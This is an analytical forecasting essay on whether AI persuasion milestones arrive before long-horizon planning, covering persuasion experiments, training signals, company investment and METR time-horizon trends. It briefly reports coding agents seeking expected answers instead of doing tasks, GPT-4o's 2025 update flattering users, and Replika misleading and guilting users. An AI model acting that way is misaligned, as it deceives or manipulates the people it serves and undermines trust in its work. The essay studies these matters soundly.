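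People on AI forums have argued over whether developers could collect enough good data on persuasion. One writer pointed out that models get almost no direct practice at influencing people. They learn from text and human ratings, which might teach them to predict what someone will do but not how to change it. To give a model that practice, a developer would have to hire many people or use a cheaper substitute, such as other AI systems. The writer expected good data to be extremely expensive and substitutes to work badly, so even advanced systems might have poor social skills.

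In reply, others noted that AI had already beaten expert persuaders and large companies have enormous archives of conversations. A company could search these for users who start with one opinion and later write that the model has convinced them. These users would be a small and unusual group, though, since many would probably have started the conversation willing to change their minds.

A model that practises persuasion on artificial people may learn the wrong skills. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, o3 was good at persuading people but failed with a programmed target whose views it could not see. Practising on targets like that might teach a model skills it doesn't need with people, and practising on gullible targets might teach it tricks that don't work on people.

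Barnes's calculation shows that a large company could afford to measure how persuasive replies are, though doing so is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues have already used such data to predict which replies will change minds. Another forum sceptic therefore overstated the problem in claiming that developers can't train for persuasiveness because they have no scalable way to measure it.

A more serious difficulty is that the rating at the end of a chat may not measure real or lasting persuasion. Barnes acknowledged that people's stated beliefs can differ from their real ones, and that data on lasting changes in behaviour is harder to collect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system trained on immediate ratings would mostly learn to produce changes that fade. The ratings are still of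 some use, because the stronger immediate effect also lasted better in this comparison. The human persuaders had a smaller effect at first, and months later it was no longer detectable.

A tactic may also stop working once people recognise it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes an experiment in which an AI became less persuasive to participants as the session went on. The researchers suggested that participants were noticing patterns in the AI's style. If so, a developer would have to keep collecting data as people adapted, whereas the rules of arithmetic do not change.

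### Evolution and Moravec's paradox

Barnes also doubted that persuasion would be easy, because our ancestors benefited from resisting manipulation. Deliberate attempts to overcome this resistance have a poor record. She mentioned MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control experiments, although she suspected it was not especially well run.

This argument is strongest against Barnes's highly competent persuader, which has to win over people who know that it may be lying. It is weaker against AI companions and assistants, because people evolved not only to be wary of strangers but also to trust those who have repeatedly helped them. People also didn't evolve to deal with a conversation partner that can produce dozens of factual claims in a few minutes.

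Moravec's paradox concerns the persuader's skill rather than the listener's resistance. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they took far more computation than one would guess from how easy they feel to people. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it seemed difficult mainly because people are bad at it.

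One forum writer used similar reasoning to predict that superhuman mathematics and programming would come long before superhuman persuasion. The writer had doubts, however, because language models could already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court and for an online forum where people invite others to change their views. Another commenter replied that people on such a forum expect careful reasoning, which has little to do with how a cult leader gains a following.

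The paradox doesn't settle which capability comes first. Language is also an old human skill, and models learned it well because people had left so much text to imitate. That text includes written arguments, but it captures rapport, tone of voice and timing only partly or not at all. This suggests that persuasion in writing should come well before persuasion in person. Long-horizon planning also draws on old abilities, such as pursuing a goal while the world changes and other people interfere, and few people write down every step of a months-long plan. The paradox may therefore delay general planning as much as face-to-face persuasion.

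### What happened in practice

The systems that out-persuaded expert debaters were general-purpose commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues gave them written instructions but describe no special training in persuasion. Nobody had to spend $100 million on practice conversations to get this result, which counts against the sceptics who thought persuasion would have to wait for such practice. It also means that persuasion arrived early for a different reason from the one Barnes emphasised.

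The best public test of persuasion training was much smaller than Barnes's proposal. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that chose among a chatbot's draft replies. At Barnes's rates, that many ten-minute chats would cost less than $200,000, and her budget would buy about 530 times as many. The reward model only selected replies, whereas full reinforcement learning would have changed the chatbot's weights. Its small gains for leading commercial models show that a modest amount of feedback helps a little, but they are much weaker evidence of what a large company could achieve with tens of millions of chats.

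The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of the conversations from the later experiments because they contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The transcripts are labelled with how much each listener's views changed, which could serve as a training signal.

Evidence about software is less direct, because developers publish few details of how they train models for long tasks. They do use reinforcement learning with correctness as one of the rewards, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms for ChatGPT. *The Horizon Gap* describes SWE-TRACE, a method that scores the intermediate steps of long software tasks against written criteria so that an agent gets feedback before the end.

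The failures of software agents also suggest that automatic checks were important. In METR's research, agents did much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program ran tests, and some tried to find the expected answers instead of doing the task. Training on automatic tests would tend to produce both problems. Neither is proof, since satisfying a demanding reviewer is harder than passing a test, however an agent was trained.

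Wei's argument has held up for software, where results are easy to check and progress has been fast. It did not predict how much persuasive ability models would gain without a persuasion score to train on.

### Persuasion as a by-product of general ability

Karpathy says a system that can't practise with automatic rewards has to rely on imitation or on abilities that carry over from other training. Written persuasion draws on wide knowledge, clear prose and quick responses to objections. Developers want all of these for other reasons, so a model can become persuasive without practising persuasion.

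However, a skill learned as a by-product of imitation may level off near the standard of the people imitated. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human speed and length, it tied with coached debaters, and its advantage without those limits came from producing more text. We would expect this result if models had learned to argue about as well as human experts but could do it much faster. If so, further improvement might require direct feedback on persuasion, and the cost of that feedback would matter again.

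General ability also matters for Barnes's assistant bot, which users come to trust because its checkable answers are right. Developers can train much of this reliability with the automatic checks that Wei describes, so these checks could speed up persuasion as well as planning. But an adviser good enough for people to follow on every important decision may also be close to making long plans. In a forum discussion about highly persuasive AI, one commenter objected that such a scenario depends on people deferring to a competent adviser and requires little special skill at persuasion. The more an AI's influence comes from competent advice, the smaller the gap between the persuasion and planning milestones is likely to be.

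A companion bot's milestone requires an emotional bond after some months. Training directly on that result would involve the same delay and uncertainty about which actions deserve credit as any other months-long task, problems that Barnes's ten-minute chats avoid. A developer could instead use short-term signals, such as whether the user comes back the next day. These are plentiful once a product has many users, but they reward attachment rather than control over the user's opinions, and the milestone requires both.

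### What training on approval produces

Companies also train models on whether users like the answers. *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion*, a forum post, argues that this inevitably selects for persuasion, because people will mistake persuasive answers for correct ones. That claim is too strong, because people also choose answers for being clear, friendly or correct, and an answer that convinces a user that it is good may not change her politics.

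Barnes made a more careful version of the argument in 2021, noting that a company can cheaply ask people whether an explanation convinced them but needs experts to find out whether it was correct. Training on simple customer feedback would therefore tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. A commenter added that the difficulty is greatest in philosophy, where there is little agreement even on what makes an answer correct. The later persuasion experiments support her concern about accuracy. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), so a reward based on their reactions would do little to discourage falsehood.

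In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began returning all users to an earlier version three days later.

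User feedback is also far more plentiful than paid practice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a hundred rated a single reply each week, OpenAI would collect 30 million ratings in six weeks. Each rating would reveal less about persuasion than one of Barnes's paid chats, but would cost almost nothing.

Flattery is different from the persuasion that most experiments measure. A flattering model agrees with the user, while Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to argue for an assigned position, often against the listener's view. Training on approval could even make a model worse at arguing this way, by teaching it to concede. Such training is better suited to building the trust and attachment that companion and assistant bots depend on. The update is also evidence about propensity, since it changed what the model did unasked.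 It doesn't show how persuasive the model could have been if instructed to persuade.

OpenAI's review process missed the model's flattery, even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests checked for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. After the release, users noticed within days because the flattery was so obvious. A model that gained users' trust more gradually could score just as well in a small user trial, and users would have less reason to complain.

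## Who invests in persuasion and who in long-horizon agents

A capability that is cheap to train may still arrive late if nobody pays to train it. Forethought lists attention and investment among the factors that decide which AI transformation comes first. It suggests asking whether people are already pushing towards a technology, whether anyone will have a reason to do so later, and whether social or political resistance might hinder it. Persuasion attracts more money if one counts advertising, which earns far more than AI agents do, but the companies that build the most capable models probably put more research into agents.

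### The market for persuasion in 2021

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes estimated that companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020. A small percentage of that would pay for major machine-learning projects, and the $100 million she allowed for developing a persuasive system is 0.025% of it. She guessed that propaganda spending was tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, but she had seen no estimate she considered reliable.

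Companion apps were small by comparison. Replika, which sells an AI friend or partner, claimed 7 million users, but Barnes suspected that far fewer were active. Xiaoice, a chatbot persona that Microsoft began developing in China in 2014, apparently had two to three million users on its "Virtual Lover" service. Customers already paid for language models to do a more ordinary kind of persuasion, writing marketing copy, which was one of the models' biggest uses.

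Barnes doubted that a large industry would necessarily produce good AI research. Pharmaceutical companies are enormous, but DeepMind, an AI company, developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Only a few organisations are good at creating powerful new machine learning, so advertisers and propaganda departments might spend heavily for years without making AI any more persuasive.

This caveat applies less to advertising than it once did. Meta released what it calls its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in 2026, and OpenAI now sells advertisements in ChatGPT. Some companies that profit from advertising can therefore develop the technology themselves, though political campaigns still can't.

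### Advertising on social media and in ChatGPT

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Almost all of it came from advertising, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the company's AI investments were already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue through more engagement, better recommendations and more efficient monetisation.

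None of those improvements requires an advertisement to change anyone's mind. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, which together account for about 25% growth in ad revenue. Daily users rose by only 3%, so the average person saw about 7% more ads. The higher price might reflect persuasion, because advertisers bid more for ads that produce more sales. But they also bid more when a system gets better at finding people who were about to buy anyway, or when more advertisers compete for the same space. An ad for running shoes that reaches someone already shopping for them may get credit for a sale without persuading anybody.

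Meta's investment figures are just as hard to interpret. The company expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, but the same data centres can train a frontier model, rank posts or choose ads. Only part of that sum should therefore count as investment in persuasion.

Optimizing products to hold users' attention has also become expensive. In August Meta announced an agreement with 52 US attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media, under which it would pay up to about $18.6 billion. The charge it recorded in the third quarter was about 15% of that quarter's revenue. A company that expected more payments of this size would have a reason to limit how strongly its products hold users' attention, though Meta still made a profit after the charge.

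OpenAI's advertising business is tiny compared with Meta's, but its ads appear inside a chatbot, where a persuader can reply to the user. OpenAI began testing ads in the US earlier in 2026. By October it was offering them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to company statements reported in CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI has a strong reason to earn money from these users, because only about 8.5% of weekly ChatGPT users pay for it, according to a figure the company reportedly gave investors in November.

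OpenAI announced in August that its ads had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, meaning they would bring in $1 billion over a year at their recent pace. In December its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualising revenue from the busiest shopping season inflates the figure. Even at $3 billion, ChatGPT's ads would bring in over a year what Meta brings in over about four days.

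Rising revenue also doesn't show that the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. Many advertisers may have been trying out a new medium, so their repeat spending in 2027 will be better evidence than their first campaigns.

The sponsored agents matter more for the forecast than the ads do. OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers in September. In November it introduced tools that let companies deploy agents to talk with prospective customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A sales agent has a short conversation with a customer, who then buys or doesn't. This is very close to the practice Barnes imagined paying people $20 an hour to provide, but the advertiser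 pays and the result is an action rather than a rating. OpenAI could use those results to train its models, though neither CNA nor PYMNTS reports that it does.

### Companion apps, campaigns and governments

Companion apps earn money when users become attached to them, so their business comes closest to rewarding the behaviour in Barnes's companion-bot milestone. She described Replika misleading users about how far the bot could learn and grow, making them feel guilty and using game-like rewards to keep them talking. Marketers in Japan had used Xiaoice to promote products and supposedly made far more sales per contact than with coupons or ordinary advertising. In her pessimistic scenario for 2026, companions are free to use and brands pay for the bots to recommend their products.

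Barnes's user numbers are five years old and don't show how big the market is today, but her account of the incentives is less dated. A companion company wants users to keep coming back, but it gains nothing from changing their politics unless somebody pays for that too. Replika also ran partly on general language models, so much of the improvement in such a product can come from other people's research.

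Political campaigns are even further from the research. A party contesting the 2026 US midterm elections could have downloaded an open model or rented a commercial one whose developer permitted political use. Its own spending would go on instructions, voter data and delivery. The experiments described earlier showed that good instructions can make a model noticeably more persuasive. But the campaign's work ends with the election, and because the ballot is secret, the campaign can't find out which conversations won votes.

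Governments have more money and patience. Barnes cited an estimate that party workers in China write about 500 million social media posts to improve opinion of the Communist Party. Barnes also cited a *Foreign Affairs* report that Russia's Internet Research Agency spent $1.25 million a month on disinformation around the 2016 US election. At that rate, the agency would have needed almost seven years to spend $100 million. Barnes thought the monthly sum surprisingly small but acknowledged that Russia might have spent more elsewhere.

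Those operations paid people to write posts. Barnes cited a study, based on 2016 data, which found that the Chinese state was not using automation in its propaganda at home or abroad, although the party's propaganda department had since published plans to use AI for what it called "thought management". All these figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a guide to what governments would pay for human propagandists but a poor guide to what governments now spend on AI.

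Even a large propaganda budget might fund little research. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, authoritarian states spend something like $100 million a year on basic research into AI propaganda and billions on producing and distributing it. Some troll farms may not be trying to persuade anyone. Barnes described a leaked report, which she wasn't sure was authentic, on Facebook pages run by troll farms. It concluded that most of the people behind the pages wanted money and posted whatever attracted the most engagement. Better AI would help them attract attention, and any change in belief would be a side effect.

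### Coding agents and automated research

Anthropic has never sold advertising, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the company's October prospectus that it plans to. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

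Anthropic deliberately focused on training models for coding early on, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits that focus with winning it a steady stream of business customers. The revenue from coding agents alone is harder to establish. The investor website inter.capital, in *meet the father of claude*, puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic's agent Claude Code at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. This is a weak source, but if the figures are about right, Claude Code reached that rate roughly nine months before ChatGPT's advertising did.

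Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token, a small unit of the text or code a model processes. An agent that can work through a long project uses more tokens than one that gives up after ten minutes, so the company profits from longer horizons. But a thousand short requests can cost as much as one long project, and a wasteful agent brings in more revenue than an efficient one until the customer notices the waste. Revenue from coding agents is therefore evidence that people will pay for finished work, but not of how long the tasks were, let alone that the agents can make the months-long plans in Barnes's milestone.

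Spending on computing power is better evidence of research effort. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. At that rate, Anthropic spends the $100 million in Barnes's persuasion project about every three days. A frontier developer could easily afford such a project, so whether it pursues one depends on whether it wants to.

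Tom's Hardware doesn't break down the $5.93 billion by capability, and Anthropic treats its computing power as a single resource shared across all its work. The estimate also doesn't separate out reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces where agents practise. Part of the total is employees using Claude to do their jobs, which may speed up research but isn't research itself.

The companies' stated plans also give some evidence of where they invest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator who writes as thezvi, reads the prospectus as resting on a core plan of "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* supplied the success rates discussed earlier, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both goals require agents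 that can pursue long, open-ended projects. Mowshowitz points out that a prospectus is partly a sales pitch, but it would be strange for a company to tell investors that its survival depends on a plan and then not work on it.

The shortage of computing power also favors investing in agents over persuasion. Anthropic reports that customers want more computing power than it has, and in the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing. If it used some of that computing power to make Claude a better political debater, it would have less for serving those customers or training a better coding agent.

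Figures for OpenAI as a whole are less reliable. PYMNTS relays press reports, one of them from an unnamed source, that the company told investors it had third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic's half-year figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file with the US securities regulator. The filing carries the usual warning that its contents are incomplete and may change. A forecaster should still give it more weight than the press reports, and shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small differences between the two companies.

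### What each actor pays for

Spending in the persuasion market does not necessarily fund persuasion capability. When an advertiser buys a million impressions, the purchase only adds to the seller's income, which may then pay for something unrelated. Amazon and Google, which have two of the world's largest advertising businesses, are both major investors in Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. To the extent that this money comes from advertising profits, the persuasion market is funding coding agents.

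The table sets out the incentives. The lengths are rough judgements from how each product or operation works.

| Actor | What it pays for | Behaviour it rewards | Length of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Frontier models, recommendations and ad systems | Attention, clicks and purchases | Seconds per ad, repeated over years |
| OpenAI's advertising business | Ad tools and sponsored agents | Advertisers' spending, and perhaps sales | One conversation |
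| Companion apps | Personas, often on someone else's model | Attachment and return visits | Months or years |
| Political campaigns | Instructions, voter data and delivery | Votes and donations | Minutes, repeated until the election |
| Governments running influence operations | Staff, accounts and content | Reach and the appearance of agreement | Seconds per post, over years |
| Businesses that use coding agents | Metered use of a model | Finished work | Minutes to days |
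| Anthropic and OpenAI as developers | Training and research on agents | Long, reliable work, especially AI research | Hours to days, with longer as the aim |

The actors who most want lasting influence over people mostly adapt models that others have built. The exceptions are governments that can pressure an AI company. Barnes thought an authoritarian state might do this by playing companies off against each other. Frontier developers mainly earn money from persuasion that takes seconds and from work that takes hours. Of Barnes's milestones, these incentives favor the assistant bot most, because customers already pay for reliable work. They favor the companion bot less, and hardly anyone in the table has a commercial reason to build her highly competent persuader.

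Meta is the hardest case to classify, because it builds frontier models and earns most of its revenue from advertising. If better ad selection counts as persuasion, Meta's spending alone could reverse the comparison. If Anthropic devoted a tenth of its $5.93 billion to long-horizon work, a share chosen only for illustration, it would spend about $590 million in six months. One per cent of Meta's revenue over the same length of time would be about $1.2 billion, twice as much. If ad selection doesn't count, since it mostly finds receptive people and leaves the message to the advertiser, Meta's direct spending on persuasion could be close to nothing. No published figure shows which is closer to the truth.

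### Which capability gets more direct research

AI companies probably put considerably more direct research effort into long-horizon agents than into persuasive conversation. Anthropic has organised its business around agents and OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, but neither has announced a comparable project to make its models change people's minds. Companies have less reason to advertise work on persuasion, so their silence about it is weaker evidence than their announcements about agents. They also have a commercial reason to favour agents, because a customer can see whether an agent finished the job and will pay again if it did.

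An anecdote also suggests that few people at AI companies work on persuasion. In an October 2026 online discussion of why AI could solve hard mathematics problems but still wrote rather dull prose, the policy researcher Miles Brundage suggested that about two people were working on the writing. He was not giving an actual count, and Mowshowitz doubted the explanation, since better writing would be worth a lot of money and 50 more people might not be enough to achieve it. Good prose and persuasion are also different skills. But if companies do neglect writing, which has an obvious market and no stigma, they probably don't have large teams working on political argument.

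The conclusion is much firmer for software than for the general planner in Barnes's definition. Coding agents improve through work on checkable tasks, and some of that improvement may not carry over to running a business or a campaign. Office work is a step towards general planning, but Anthropic's customers pay for both coding and office work, and the reported totals don't separate them.

A capability that receives more direct effort also doesn't necessarily arrive earlier. Written persuasion has so far come largely as a by-product of general ability, so research spending on coding agents can speed up progress in planning without slowing persuasion, and may even improve it. That spending probably helps companion bots less.

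Sponsored agents are the most likely route to more direct research on persuasion. If OpenAI trained them on completed sales, it would be the first frontier developer to earn money by making conversations more persuasive. At a $3 billion run rate, 4% of a year's advertising revenue would cover Barnes's entire budget.

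## Turning the evidence into a probability

To predict which milestone comes first, a forecaster has to estimate dates for both persuasion and planning. Experiments give dates for the easier milestones, and trends give rough dates for some of the harder ones. The arguments about training signals and investment mostly affect how much she should trust those trends.

### Dating the milestones

The table compares three persuasion milestones with three planning milestones. It dates each milestone by the release of the models that passed the test, because publication dates also depend on how quickly researchers work. The first two planning columns use METR's 50% time horizon.

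| | One-hour software task (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | Eight-hour software task (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Barnes's months-long general plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beats ordinary people in a text debate (GPT-4, March 2023)** | Persuasion first, by about 23 months | Persuasion first, by about 35 months | Untested |
| **Beats elite debaters in a text chat (models available by August 2025)** | Planning first, by at most 6 months | Persuasion first, by at least 6 months | Untested |
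| **Barnes's highly competent persuasion** | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Going by these dates, AI beat elite debaters shortly after it could do an hour's programming but before it could do a day's. Changing either threshold can therefore reverse the order.

The cell where planning comes first is the least secure. ChatGPT-4o was probably one of the models that beat the debaters, and versions of it had been available since May 2024. One of those versions might have won before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out if anyone had arranged the contest. The cell to its right is more secure. METR's interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Even if that model could already do a day's work, it came out in November 2025, three months after the persuasive models.

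The top row depends on which study one uses. GPT-4 had personal data about its opponents when it out-persuaded them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no significant difference between AI and people, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Most of the variation between studies came from the model, the design of the conversation and the topic. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by giving the human persuaders an incentive to win. Using that test would move the date later and shorten persuasion's lead.

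Some of the untested cells are easier to guess than others. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, so it's safe to assume no system could do a chief executive's job before GPT-4 won its debates. The bottom right-hand cell is the one Barnes cared about, and neither of its milestones has a date.

### Extrapolating to a working month

Forecasters can estimate when AI will be able to complete longer software tasks by extending METR's trend. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it from 16 hours takes log<sub>2</sub>(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

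AI would reach a time horizon of one working month in about 10 months at METR's doubling time since 2024, which is 89 days. It would take about 14 months at four months per doubling, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, and about 22 months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days. Counting from early 2026, the date would fall between roughly the end of 2026 and early 2028.

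Other starting points give similar answers. The newsletter Understanding AI started from GPT-5's three-hour time horizon, assumed a doubling every six or seven months, and projected month-long tasks in 2028. If GPT-6 Astra could do a week's work in September 2026, as press accounts suggest, two more doublings would bring the horizon to a month around May 2027. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* includes a scenario in which progress slows from a doubling every 3.5 months to one every seven by the end of 2026. If the slowdown happened all at once in December, the horizon would still reach a working month around mid-2027.

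This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all these estimates rely on METR's measurements or similar ones. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. The new figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days, and that uncertainty alone puts the wait anywhere from 12 to 18 months. METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that such choices matter more as models approach the top of the task set. Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes, which supports counting doublings in this range, but a month is far longer than nearly all the tasks he analysed.

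A 167-hour horizon would also fall short of Barnes's planning milestone, because it would mean only that an agent completes about half of the month-long software tasks that a program can score. Her milestone involves general plans that cross several domains and take months of calendar time, and no established trend covers these. The next table shows the effects of two smaller changes, requiring 80% success and using real work instead of test tasks.

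| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 4 hours (METR's tasks, 80% success) | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 35 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research work, 80% success) | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 60 months |

The first two rows start in early 2026 and the last in October 2026, so the table's dates run from about the end of 2026 to late 2031. The 16-minute figure is Naam's estimate. He points out that, because growth is exponential, even a hundredfold error amounts to only about seven doublings. But OpenAI's real-work horizon has lagged behind METR's trend, so the bottom row's date may be too early.

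### The probability that one milestone comes first

Once a forecaster has an average date and a spread for each milestone, she can calculate the chance of each order. As before, T<sub>P</sub> is the arrival date of the persuasion milestone and T<sub>L</sub> that of the planning milestone. Let μ<sub>P</sub> and μ<sub>L</sub> be their averages, σ<sub>P</sub> and σ<sub>L</sub> their standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between them. If the dates follow a joint normal distribution, then

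P(T<sub>P</sub> < T<sub>L</sub>) = Φ((μ<sub>L</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>) / s), where s = √(σ<sub>P</sub>² + σ<sub>L</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>P</sub>σ<sub>L</sub>)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gap, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its average.

In an invented example, a forecaster expects planning to arrive one year after persuasion, with standard deviations of 1.5 years for persuasion's date and 2 years for planning's. If the two dates are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the gap, s, is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5 years. The average gap is then 0.4 standard deviations, and the chance that persuasion comes first is about 66%. With a correlation of 0.8, s falls to √(6.25 − 4.8), or about 1.2 years, and the chance rises to about 80%. This increase comes entirely from assuming that the two capabilities share some delays, since the forecast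 for each date is unchanged.

To find the chance of a gap of at least g years, she subtracts g from the average gap before dividing by s. In the example, the chance that persuasion leads by at least a year is 50% whether the correlation is 0 or 0.8, because the average gap is one year. The chance that it leads by at least two years is 34% with no correlation and 20% with a correlation of 0.8. Correlation makes the more likely order even more likely, but it makes a long gap less likely. This matters for Barnes's forecast, which was about a gap of at least a year.

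Normal distributions are convenient but describe arrival dates poorly, because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected, or never, but not decades earlier. They can also put some probability in the past. If a forecaster expects planning in two years with a standard deviation of two years, the curve gives a 16% chance that it has already arrived. She should remove that 16% if tests show that systems still fail. If nobody has tested for a persuasion milestone, she should leave some probability in the past, since a system may have passed it unnoticed. With adjustments like these, it is easier to simulate thousands of possible futures and count how often each order occurs than to calculate the probabilities with a formula.

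### Placing both milestones on one scale

The correlation is hard to estimate directly because each milestone will arrive only once. One way to think about it is with a single-factor model, which assumes that AI systems have a general level of capability that rises over time and that each milestone requires a fixed level. Persuasion comes first if its milestone requires a lower level than the planning milestone. The time between them is the difference in required levels divided by the speed of progress.

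Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, can serve as the scale. Suppose the planning milestone is 15 points higher than the persuasion milestone. At 8 points a year, roughly the index's pace before it sped up in 2024, planning would come about 1.9 years after persuasion. At 15 points a year, roughly its pace since then, planning would come one year after, so faster progress shortens the wait but doesn't change the order.

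Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, and at 8 points a year, every seven and a half months. These doubling times are close to METR's recent and long-run trends, so the two measures seem to describe much the same progress.

Nobody knows the heights of Barnes's milestones. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the difference in height is 15 points with a standard deviation of 10. The third speed in the table is 1.9 times the second, for reasons explained below.

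| Speed of progress | Average-height gap lasts | Chance persuasion comes first | Chance it leads by at least a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 1.9 years | 93% | 76% |
| 15 points a year | 1 year | 93% | 50% |
| 28.5 points a year | 6 months | 93% | 9% |

A forecaster using this model could come to think a one-year lead very unlikely while staying equally confident that persuasion comes first. A forecast about the gap therefore needs updating when the speed of progress changes, even if the forecast about the order doesn't.

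Progress may have sped up recently. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain.

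Applying Anthropic's 1.9 to Epoch's index is only an illustration, since the indexes differ and one company can speed up more than the frontier does. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

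### Where the single scale breaks down

There is good evidence for a general factor in benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which one weighted combination of scores explained about 80% of the differences between models. The general-factor model also allows cyber to be the last of OpenAI's categories to reach Medium and the first to reach Critical, because each threshold can have its own height.

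However, the benchmarks behind such factors mostly have answers that are easy to check. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. The single-factor model assumes that it carries over reliably. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt this, because AI had about the same effect on opinions in the spring of 2026 as it had the previous autumn, while scores on general benchmarks kept rising.

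If progress speeds up in only one area, the order can change. Suppose the persuasion milestone is 15 points away and the planning milestone 25. If both advance 15 points a year, persuasion arrives in 12 months and planning in 20. If AI researchers nearly double the speed of progress on software but not on persuasion, planning arrives in under 11 months and comes first. Such uneven acceleration is plausible because METR's finding about Anthropic concerns well-defined tasks. It would bring forward a software-based planning milestone much more than Barnes's general one.

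A reasonable compromise is to use the general factor to model the progress both capabilities share and add separate uncertainty for each. The shared part produces the correlation in the formula. As the separate uncertainties grow, the correlation approaches zero and the order becomes less certain.

### How well extrapolation has worked

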